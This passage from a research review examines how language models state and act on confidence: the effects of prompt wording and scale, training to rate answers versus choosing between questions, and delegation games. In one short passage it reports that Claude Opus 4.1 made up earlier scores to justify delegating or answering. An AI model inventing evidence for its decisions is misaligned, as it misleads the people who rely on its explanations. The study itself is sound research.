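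It can also be hard to tell whether the signal or the cut-off has changed. Cacioli found that the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3 differed by only 0.06 in sensitivity but by 0.48 in cut-off, and concluded that instruction training had mainly moved the cut-off. But the two versions' AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.77, which suggests that the signal differed as well. AUROC is the safer guide because the sensitivity figure relies on bell curves that fitted the instruction-trained models less well. These results show that a prompt can affect both quantities, but they all concern word probabilities in small models, so they don't show how much a prompt affects the confidence a model states in words.

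### Changing the numbers on the scale

For stated confidence, the most thorough test of the scale comes from Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*. They tested six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 1,319 grade-school maths problems and 817 questions about popular misconceptions. Each model gave its answer and then a whole number for its confidence. The prompt always described the bottom of the scale as "no confidence at all" and the top as "absolute certainty", and only the numbers changed. The scales differed in three ways:

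- Granularity: 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100.
- Lower endpoint: 0, 20, 40 or 60, with the top fixed at 100.
- Irregular ranges, such as 0–73, 3–38 and 0–97.

On the usual 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Irregular ranges reduced the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On the 3–38 scale, more than half of every model's reports were still multiples of five, and between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. Raising the lower endpoint to 60 narrowed the spread of the reports. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 on the 60–100 scale.

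Like these effects, changes in ECE mostly reflect how the models use the scale. On the exam questions, moving from 0–100 to 0–20 cut GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 when the bins had equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from how the bins divided a handful of round numbers.

Dai and Wang measured discrimination with what they call meta-d′. The figures below are averages of their results over the six models. The last column shows which reports count as high confidence when the cut-off is 0.9 of the way up the scale. They also used a cut-off of 0.95.

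| Scale | Average meta-d′ | Change from 0–100 | Reports above the 0.9 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.36 | −0.17 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.47 | −0.06 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | +0.09 | 19–20 |
| 0–50 | 1.51 | −0.02 | 46–50 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | – | 91–100 |
| 40–100 | 1.35 | −0.18 | 95–100 |
| 60–100 | 1.14 | −0.39 | 97–100 |
| 0–73 | 1.39 | −0.14 | 66–73 |
| 3–38 | 1.12 | −0.41 | 35–38 |

Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five levels of granularity, so the models' knowledge did not change. Dai and Wang conclude that 0–20 is the best scale and that a narrow range harms metacognition.

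The last column is a reason for caution. The formula Dai and Wang give for meta-d′ is actually the formula for type-2 d′, which can vary with the cut-off, and here the cut-off moves with the scale. GPT-5.2's most common report, 95, counts as high confidence on the 0–100 scale but not on the 60–100 scale. With the unequal widths that Cacioli measured in other models, moving the cut-off far enough could change d′ by about 0.5, more than any average change in the table. An AUROC for each scale would help settle this, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100, where it ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

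Some of the effect is probably real. When nearly all reports fall within 3 points of one another, they can't convey many differences between questions. The gain from the 0–20 scale is small, but it appeared in all six models and in a seventh, Llama-3 8B. GPT-5.2's reports on the exam questions were also more varied on the 0–20 scale, with 2.85 bits of entropy against 1.48 on the 0–100 scale, even though the 0–20 scale has only about a fifth as many numbers. GPT-5.2's M-ratio was 0.03 higher on 0–20 than on 0–100 under the original prompt, under a prompt that assigned it the role of a calibrated forecaster, and under one that reversed the endpoint labels.

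### Changing the words

Strong models give similar reports when the scale changes from numbers to phrases. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, then again with ten phrases running from "not at all" to "completely". The intraclass correlation between the two sets of ratings (1 if they are identical) was 0.95 for OpenAI's model, 0.94 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.88 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B.

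Rewording the request while keeping a 0–1 scale had a similarly modest effect in *Look It Up* (2025). On 100 questions, confidences from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet under two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Roughly a quarter of the variance was unshared, though some of this may be noise that would also appear if the same wording were run twice. *I-CALM* (2026) reports even less sensitivity for the older GPT-4o mini. Across four paraphrases, the confidence intervals for its Brier score overlapped, and changing the confidence format made little difference. This result covers only one model and one set of factual questions.

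In a broader study, *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) varied two parts of the prompt separately. They measured how much a model's stated confidence in an answer varied across prompts, as a standard deviation on a 0–1 scale. When they reworded only the instruction to answer the question, the standard deviation averaged 0.014. When they changed the request for confidence, using seven versions with different scales, key words and verbal labels, it averaged 0.087, about six times as large. Part of that spread arises because they converted phrases into fixed numbers, counting "likely" as 0.7 whatever number the model would have written.

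An average can also hide large jumps on individual questions. When Xia and colleagues asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters which element has the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers under ten wordings of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. Stable confidence need not be informative either, since a model that always reports high confidence is very stable. On TriviaQA, stated confidence hardly changed when the instruction did, but its average AUROC was only 0.60.

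Several results suggest that rewording often changes the level of confidence without improving discrimination. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models and tried adding remarks such as criticism or approval before the question. These remarks could raise the models' stated confidence, but they did not bring it closer to the probabilities the models gave their answers. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models judged whether one variable directly causes another. Asking a small Gemma model to reason step by step lowered its ECE on three datasets but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

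Discrimination can change too, especially when the new prompt asks about something slightly different. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models to rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. On average, each model's best rating beat its confidence rating by 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability came out ahead across most of the models. Asking only about confidence would have underestimated how much these models could report about their own performance.

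The prompt can change which of two confidence measures looks better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared a score based on word probabilities with another confidence signal. The gap between their AUROCs was 0.134 with a plain question, but it reversed to −0.019 when the prompt asked for only the answer. Moving the word "Answer:" elsewhere in the prompt changed the gap by just 0.019. Sensitivity also differs between tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which had models check their own answers, found that wording mattered especially for multiple-choice questions about misconceptions, though it tried only two variants.

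A model may use many of the same internal components to state its confidence when the request is reworded. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components inside Qwen2.5 3B that contribute most to its stated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the request. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, but the size of the measured effect ranged from about half to one and a half times the original. The results fit a partly shared signal that the model converts into stated confidence differently for each prompt, but they come from one small model and one dataset.

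### Ranking instead of scoring

People often make more reliable judgements when they compare things than when they score them one at a time. Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026), in *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They had models judge their own knowledge of 15 topics, either by ranking the topics or by giving each a confidence score, for example from 1 to 5. Rankings generally correlated better than scores with human experts' ratings of what the models knew. The best method compared each document with a set that experts had already scored, and gave rank correlations of 0.74 to 1.0.

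This is some evidence that a ranking can capture knowledge that a score misses, but part of the advantage has two simpler explanations. Scoring 15 topics on a five-point scale forces ties, which lose information about order that a ranking keeps. The comparison documents also bring in the experts' own judgements, so the method with the highest correlations used information that the plain scores lacked. The experts' ratings are also only estimates of what the models know, so a stronger test would be to ask the models questions on each topic and mark the answers.

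An untrained model may therefore already do better in one format than in another, which is one more reason to score it in both when testing transfer.

### The baseline that a transfer study needs

A transfer study should test the untrained model with several wordings in each format and report every score and the spread among them, because the measured gain can depend on which wording is used for the baseline. Suppose an untrained model's AUROC in the test format is 0.66, 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.73 under five wordings (invented figures), and the trained model scores 0.73. The gain is 0.07 if the baseline uses the first wording and zero if it uses the last.

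The experimenter should then test the trained model on the same wordings and compare the scores for each wording before and after training. A wording that suits the model badly will probably lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect. It also helps to compare the trained model with the untrained model on its best wording. If the untrained model does as well with that wording, training may only have had the same effect as a better prompt.

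The study should print each prompt in full and give its share of yes replies or its distribution of reported numbers, so that readers can see whether the cut-off moved. AUROC, calculated on the same graded answers for every prompt, shows whether the signal also changed.

These precautions matter most for small gains. Park and colleagues raised d′ by 0.73 in their training format, while the largest change that any scale produced in any of Dai and Wang's models was 0.47, so the choice of prompt is unlikely to account for all of that rise. A rise of 0.1 in an unfamiliar format would be about the size of the average gain from replacing a 0–100 scale with a 0–20 scale, which required no training.

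## From rating one answer to choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues changed the task rather than just the wording or scale for rating a single answer. They trained one copy of a model to rate single answers and another to choose between two questions, then tested each copy on both tasks. Each copy improved at its own task, but most of the improvement did not carry over to the other task.

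### The two tasks

In the rating task, the model answers a question, then states its confidence in the answer. In the choosing task, it picks which of two questions it is more confident of answering correctly, then answers both.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) introduced the choosing task in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*. They wanted an alternative to ratings because ratings are coarse. GPT-4, for example, gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples in 12 datasets. They had five models, without further training, compare each question with up to 15 others, and turned the results into a score for each question using methods designed for ranking chess players and gamers. They then measured accuracy on the highest-scoring questions, averaged over every possible cut-off, and choosing beat rating by 3.5 points on average. Individual choices were noisy, though, and sometimes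 formed a cycle, with a model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

Steyvers and colleagues used the task mainly because it tests discrimination without requiring a number. It also rules out a response bias towards high confidence. A model could still favour the first question, but untrained GPT-4.1-mini chose it only 55% of the time.

### How the training targets are made

The targets come from the model's own answers. Here are the steps for one trivia question, with invented figures:

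1. Ask the model "Which river flows through Seville?" ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. It writes "Guadalquivir" six times, "the Guadalquivir River" once, "Ebro" twice and "Tagus" once.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. This gives groups of seven, two and one. (For trivia, GPT-4.1 did the grouping. For multiple choice and maths, exact matching was enough.)
3. Take the share of answers in the largest group. This is the consistency score, here 0.7.
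4. Find all the trivia questions with a consistency score of 0.7 and work out how often the most frequent answer is right. Suppose it is right 55% of the time, which gives 0.55.
5. Add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. With 0.03, the target becomes 0.58.
6. Train the model to reply that the answer is Guadalquivir and its confidence score is 0.58.

If the model had written "Ebro" seven times, the training reply would be "Ebro", still with a confidence of 0.58. The answer key affects the target only through the average accuracy in step 4.

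The choosing task needs only the consistency scores. If the Seville question has a score of 0.7 and another question has 0.4, the target reply names the Seville question. Steyvers and colleagues made 2,000 such pairs for each of three subjects.

Step 4 corrects for overconfidence, since consistent answers can be wrong. On hard exam questions, a consistency of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35. When Steyvers and colleagues left this step out, ECE was 0.27 higher but AUROC barely changed.

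They also discarded many questions on which all ten answers agreed, so that high-consistency questions would not dominate the data. This made the test sets harder. On the maths problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer fell from 46% to 23%. An untrained model that reports about 0.9 on nearly everything will look more overconfident on such a set than on an ordinary sample of questions, where its ECE would have been lower.

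### Two ways to score a choice

Steyvers and colleagues scored the choices in two ways. AUCc is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher consistency score. AUCa uses only the pairs in which the model answered one question correctly and the other wrongly, and is the share in which it chose the one it got right. For both, 0.5 is chance. The following pairs are invented:

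| Consistency of Q1 and Q2 | Answers to Q1 and Q2 | Choice | AUCc | AUCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | right, wrong | Q1 | hit | hit |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | wrong, right | Q1 | hit | miss |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | right, right | Q2 | miss | not counted |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | right, wrong | Q1 | miss | hit |

AUCc is 2/4, or 0.50, and AUCa is 2/3, or 0.67. AUCc measures what the choosing task trained, but AUCa comes closer to measuring metacognitive skill and is the counterpart of the AUROC for ratings.

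### Gains in the trained task

Rating practice made GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings more informative on all three test sets. On maths (GSM8K), AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. On university-level exam questions (MMLU-PRO), AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, and on trivia from 0.75 to 0.83. After training, one written number was about as informative as the consistency of ten sampled answers, which gives AUROCs of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.79 on the same test sets.

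Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. After practice at rating answers from all three training sets, AUROC on questions about popular misconceptions, medicine and law rose by 0.05 on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07). ECE fell by 0.03 on average, although it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on the misconception questions.

Practice in choosing between two questions raised AUCc by 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) on the subjects used in training and by 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) on the new ones. AUCa rose by 0.05 on both (0.00 to 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.09, respectively). The model therefore became better at predicting its own consistency, but only slightly better at picking the question it would get right. Steyvers and colleagues also trained copies of the model to choose on a single subject, but this helped little on the other two training subjects, where AUCc changed by between −0.03 and 0.02.

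### Transfer between the tasks

The tables below give the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three subjects. The last three rows of each table cover new subjects. The first table shows how well the model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AUROC of ratings | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to choose | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (exam questions) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
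| GSM8K (maths) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The second shows how often its choices agreed with the consistency scores.

| AUCc of choices | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to choose | Trained on both |
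|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (exam questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Steyvers and colleagues based their main estimates of transfer on the three new subjects. Practice in choosing between questions changed the AUROC of the ratings by −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) and their ECE by 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02). Practice in rating answers changed AUCc by −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) and AUCa by 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03). None of these changes is an improvement, and AUCc got slightly worse.

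After rating practice, AUCa fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on misconceptions but rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 on law. The unweighted average of these changes is 0.03, but the pooled change is 0.00, so the pooled figure must depend on how the analysis weighted or selected the pairs. The AUCa result is therefore less reliable than the AUCc result.

New subjects are also a weak test of transfer, because rating practice improved the ratings themselves by only 0.05 there. The subjects used in training give a clearer test, and the study's best evidence that practice in rating does not improve choosing. On these, rating practice raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings by 0.11 to 0.24, but AUCc changed by only 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01, and AUCa by −0.01, −0.07 and 0.01. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the same result. Its ratings improved by 0.20 on the exam questions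 and 0.22 on maths, while its AUCc moved by 0.01 at most.

Practice at choosing between two questions may transfer slightly to rating answers in one of the two models. It raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on all three training subjects, by 0.08, 0.02 and 0.03, about a quarter of the gain from rating practice. Of these, only the 0.08 rise, on 1,000 exam questions, is larger than chance would usually produce. In Llama, the changes were 0.04, −0.03 and −0.06.

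### Training on both tasks

Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on the two tasks together. Compared with training on ratings alone, joint training raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on new subjects by 0.03 (0.01 to 0.06) and lowered their ECE by 0.04 (0.02 to 0.05). Llama's ratings improved by 0.03 on both measures.

The effect on choosing differed between the models. Joint training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUCc on new subjects from 0.67 with choosing practice alone to 0.73, and about two thirds of the gain came from the legal questions. Llama's AUCc fell from 0.69 to 0.66, a small but statistically clear drop (−0.04 to −0.02).

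This is not zero-shot format transfer, because the training included both formats. Joint training can show that practice in one task adds something to practice in the other, but not that the model works on a format it wasn't trained on. Showing that would require testing the jointly trained model on a third format, such as abstention, which Steyvers and colleagues suggest as future work.

They interpret the gains as a sign that joint training creates partly shared representations of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the model trained on more examples. If the joint training set pooled the two separate ones, it contained 10,800 examples, against 4,800 for rating alone. A control with 10,800 rating examples would show whether the gains came from mixing the tasks or only from the extra examples. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings also improved only on new subjects, as the first table shows. And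 if both tasks drew on one improved signal, Llama's choices should not have got worse.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) also used joint training in *CALIBER*. They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before reasoning about a problem and again after answering it. They argue that these are different quantities, because only the second can depend on the answer. They therefore trained the first to match the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second to match whether the answer given was right.

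They scored only the late number. On maths, joint training gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best single-confidence method, and an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.793. It also gave the larger model the lowest ECE, but two single-confidence methods slightly beat its AUROC of 0.797. On trivia and graduate-level science questions, joint training gave both models the lowest ECE but never the highest AUROC. In this study, training on two kinds of confidence mainly brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, and did less to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

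### Are rating and choosing separate routines?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and choosing as "distinct metacognitive routines", not as two expressions of one signal. Most of the improvement does stay within the trained task, but several other features of the experiment could have produced the same pattern, even in a model with a single signal.

Steyvers and colleagues expected that practice at choosing between two questions would not improve ECE, but they were surprised that it did not improve AUROC either. Ties between ratings may be part of the reason. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. If the practice sharpened the model's internal confidence signal but its ratings stayed clustered, they would hide most of the improvement. The ECE figures fit this explanation because they barely changed. On the three training subjects,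 they were 0.61, 0.75 and 0.41 before the practice and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.43 after it.

The maths results also suggest that GPT-4.1-mini could use information missing from its ratings. Before any training, its choices on maths had an AUCa of 0.75, while its ratings had an AUROC of 0.53. Rating practice raised the AUROC to 0.76. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the pairs used for AUCa had to differ in consistency, which probably made them easier. Llama also showed no such gap. Still, rating practice may only have taught GPT-4.1-mini to use information in its ratings that it already used in its choices, which would not improve the choices.

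An experimenter could test this by measuring confidence as the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If practice at choosing between two questions improves that average but not the number the model writes, the model has a better signal than its written answer shows.

Timing might explain why rating practice failed to improve choosing, though the scale cannot. The model rates its confidence after writing an answer, but chooses between two questions before answering either. It may have learned to judge a written answer, which it does not have when it chooses.

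Models assess themselves considerably better when they can see their own answers. When Shrivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare questions without showing it its answers, its score on their measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, although the new prompt also asked about difficulty instead of confidence. Finlay and colleagues trained two versions of their smaller model with the same target, the success rate over several attempts. AUROC on maths was 0.793 for the version that gave its confidence after answering and 0.681 for the version that gave it before.

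In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, while it rated answers to trivia questions. They found that a confidence signal forms at the line break just after the answer, and that the model retrieves it later when it states its confidence. When they replaced the activity at that line break with activity from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Trying to raise or lower confidence at the last position before the answer had no effect.

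If GPT-4.1-mini and Llama work similarly, rating practice could improve the use of a signal that forms too late to help with choosing. This is uncertain, because Kumaran and colleagues did not study choices or models trained to rate. Repairing this one position also restored only part of the model's confidence, so other pathways probably contribute.

Crossing the two tasks with the two orders would fix this. One group of models would rate before answering and another after, and each group would then choose both with and without its answers in view. If rating after answering improves the choices made with answers in view, timing caused the failure. If it does not, the case for separate routines is much stronger.

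Both copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating target replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. It found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new versions of the rules, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise the old rules.

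In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trace much of this difference to training prompts that never change. They trained models to solve a box-pushing puzzle with the commands up, down, left and right, then asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Success usually fell to near zero because the models kept writing the old words. When the scoring program accepted the old words, the models did almost as well as in training. Giving the commands random names during training largely solved the problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. In its simplified model, supervised training generalises as long as the training data include the necessary methods often enough.

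Steyvers and colleagues used nearly uniform rating prompts, so the models may have learned to respond to only one kind of prompt. A fairer test of supervised training would train the model on varied rating prompts, with percentages, verbal labels and yes-or-no questions, and use the choice between two questions only for testing. If the model then chose better, the narrow training data would explain the original failure.

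It is less clear that reinforcement learning would help. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model almost always gave one of a few high numbers, and reinforcement learning can hardly strengthen answers the model never gives. Supervised training on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning improved both measures. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, however, the same kind of reward raised AUROC without this earlier training, from 0.64 to 0.75 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.81 in the larger one.

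Neither study tested a change from rating to choosing. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), which rewards a model for matching its yes-or-no claims of knowledge to its actual answers instead of having it imitate target replies. The model improved in an "I don't know" format absent from the training. However, the model, the tasks and the measures were all different. To isolate the effect of the training method, an experiment would have to train the same model to rate the same questions, once by imitation and once by reward, and then compare how well the two versions choose between questions.

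Both AUCa and AUCc are noisy. AUCa discards every pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, only about 320 of 1,000 random pairs remain, and chance can move the score by about 0.05 either way. AUCc keeps all the pairs, but it calculates each reference score from only ten answers. Suppose a model would give its most common answer 60% of the time on one question and 70% on another. When the two consistency scores differ, they are in the wrong order about 29% of the time. AUCc then penalises a model that chooses correctly.

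This noise could hide a small transfer, particularly in AUCa. It cannot explain the whole result, because AUCc was precise enough to detect the gains from choosing practice, and the interval for rating practice on new subjects excludes any gain. Taking more samples per question and using pairs with a wide gap in consistency would make the test more sensitive.

Two models are too few to show whether the failure is general, especially as the effect of joint training on choosing differed between them. Both also had to reply in a fixed form that left no room for reasoning. A model that can reason in writing could rate each question and choose the one with the higher number, so rating practice might transfer simply because the model does the old task as a step in the new one. Written reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this. It slightly lowered GPT-4o's score in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments,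 though GPT-4o had no practice in rating.

Steyvers and colleagues have published the models' responses, so one check requires no further training. For each test pair, a researcher could look up the ratings that the copy trained to rate gave to the two questions, then choose the question with the higher rating. If these choices are much better than the model's own, the model can produce the information that choosing requires but does not use it when asked to choose. That would show a gap between the tasks, but not whether the timing, the prompt or a separate routine causes it.

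Intervening inside the model could help answer this last question. An experimenter could find the pattern of activity that raises or lowers the model's ratings, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and add it while the model considers one of two questions. If the model then tends to choose that question, the two tasks share a signal, even if practice in one does not improve the other. If the pattern changes ratings but never choices, even when the model can see the answers, separate routines would be the better explanation.

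## From acting on confidence to stating it

Steyvers and colleagues found that training a model to rate its confidence in an answer barely improved its ability to choose which of two questions it was more confident about, and vice versa. Both tasks require the model to report its confidence. In a delegation task, the model either answers a question or hands it to someone else, without reporting its confidence, and the experimenter checks whether the model handed over the questions it would have got wrong.

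### Why action is a separate test

Language models learn from text in which people often describe how sure they are, so a model asked for its confidence can write what a person would probably have written, without using any information about itself. To get around this, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a test they are likely to fail.

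In a delegation task, a model's score falls if it keeps the questions it will fail and hands over the ones it would pass, however sensible its explanation. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, sometimes explained its decisions in Ackerman's experiment. In one reply it made up a score of 11 out of 50 on earlier questions and concluded that it should delegate, while in another it made up a score of 32 out of 50 and concluded that it should answer.

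A model's decision to act can also depend on wording rather than ability. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested nine open models on two sets of problems and let them either answer or delegate to a tool. Changing the wording of a sentence from confidence to doubt raised the delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Which decisions changed had little to do with which problems the models could solve unaided. A measure of how well the changes targeted the right problems was positive for all nine models on one set, but negative for five of the nine on the other. An experimenter therefore has to show that delegation follows the model's own chance of success, not merely that the model sometimes delegates.

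### How the Delegate Game works

Ackerman's test, the Delegate Game, has four steps:

1. Give the model every question in an ordinary test and record which ones it gets right.
2. Show it a history of 50 other questions, with its own answers and with marks for the answers of a simulated teammate. The model can work out from the marks how good the teammate is, but it sees no marks for itself.
3. Present the remaining questions one at a time. The model answers or delegates, with the aim of getting as many correct answers as possible for the team.
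4. Compare each decision with the result from step 1.

Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between early 2024 and August 2025, and trained none of them for the game. The questions were 447 multiple-choice, graduate-level science problems from GPQA and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, which need short written answers. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science problems and a multiple-choice version of the factual questions, to separate the effect of subject from that of question format. On average, the models correctly answered 48% of the multiple-choice questions and 23% of the short-answer ones.

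The main score is the correlation between whether the model chose to answer a question in the game and whether it had answered that question correctly in the ordinary test. A correlation of 1 means that the model delegated exactly the questions it had failed, and 0 means that its decisions were unrelated to its test results.

The correlation needs correcting, because a model can do fairly well by delegating whatever looks difficult. A question about the exact length of a little-known song looks difficult to anyone, so handing it over requires no self-knowledge. Ackerman used a partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that other measured variables can account for. These were:

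- the subject of the question, with the difficulty rating that people gave the science problems and the type of answer that the factual questions called for
- the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters
- for models that return word probabilities, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

### How well the models delegated

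After these corrections, many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had failed, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation across all models and all four question sets was 0.3, and few models showed a clear effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, gives correlations without the corrections, the highest being 0.32. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions. It would reach 0.32 by attempting 66% of the questions it can answer and 34% of those it can't, which is a type-2 d′ of about 0.8. If its teammate were right half the time regardless of the question, the team would score 58%, compared with 50% for either alone.

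Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science problems and 8.6 on the factual questions. Ackerman gives several reasons why the other models did not. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often, and some models hardly delegated even to a teammate who was always right. Grok 3 delegated too much. The models were also inconsistent, and nearly 30% of their answers to the questions they kept differed from those they gave in the ordinary test.

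Correctness is a crude guide to what a model could have known about itself. A model may be confident and wrong, and delegation can't follow a warning that the model never had. Ackerman therefore also used the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities, where they were available. This is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the four options in the ordinary test:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

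The entropy is 0 bits if the model puts all its probability on one option and 2 bits if it divides the probability equally among four. For the best model, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate was almost 0.5, so its decisions were more closely related to its uncertainty than to its errors.

### Multiple-choice and short-answer questions

The early results suggested that models could judge their knowledge only when they could see the possible answers. The interim report measured accuracy lift, or how much more accurate a model is on the questions it keeps than on the whole test. Eight of 11 models had a lift above chance on the multiple-choice science problems, but only two did on the short-answer factual questions. Changing the format reversed much of this pattern. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when these became multiple-choice,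 while the science problems became harder to judge as short-answer questions.

But accuracy lift depends on more than self-knowledge. A model that delegates nearly every question gives little evidence of whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can also lose points by changing its answer between the test and the game. Question format also matters, because a guess among four options has about a 25% chance of being right, while a guess at an obscure name or date is almost always wrong.

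The correlations are less sensitive to these problems and differ less between the question sets. In the final results, the difference between multiple-choice and short-answer questions was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), nor was the one between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32). With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of format. The results do show that the models can delegate sensibly even when they aren't given the answer among a set of options.

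### Other explanations for good delegation

The corrections for apparent difficulty matter because the models relied heavily on how hard a question looked. Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own results did, but nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they were better than average at those questions.

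No list of cues is complete, and a model may use one that Ackerman did not measure. Subtracting difficulty can also remove part of a real confidence signal, because a model that has one will be less confident on questions that are hard for everyone. A more direct check would test whether other models' failures predict a model's delegation as well as its own failures do. If they do, the model has only learned which questions are hard.

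*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) gives some reason to expect this outcome. It examined yes-or-no confidence judgements from many models and found that a single factor shared by all the models accounted for most of the pattern. On three of six benchmarks, a simple classifier using only surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence did at least as well as the model's final yes or no. These results concern reports of confidence, not decisions to delegate, so they don't contradict Ackerman's findings, but they show why a correlation between a model's confidence and its own results is not enough to establish self-knowledge.

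A model could also delegate the right questions without assessing its confidence, because the possible replies compete for probability. In the standard game, the model writes either the letter of an answer or a letter that means "delegate", whichever is most probable. Suppose the delegation letter always has a probability of 0.3. If the model is sure of its answer, that answer's letter might get the remaining 0.7, so the model answers. If it has no idea, the four answer letters get about 0.175 each, so it delegates.

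Ackerman tested this explanation with a version of the game in which the model first decides only whether to answer or delegate, then sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The correlation with entropy weakened, but the models generally still showed it, so competition between letters may explain part of the effect in the standard game, but not all of it.

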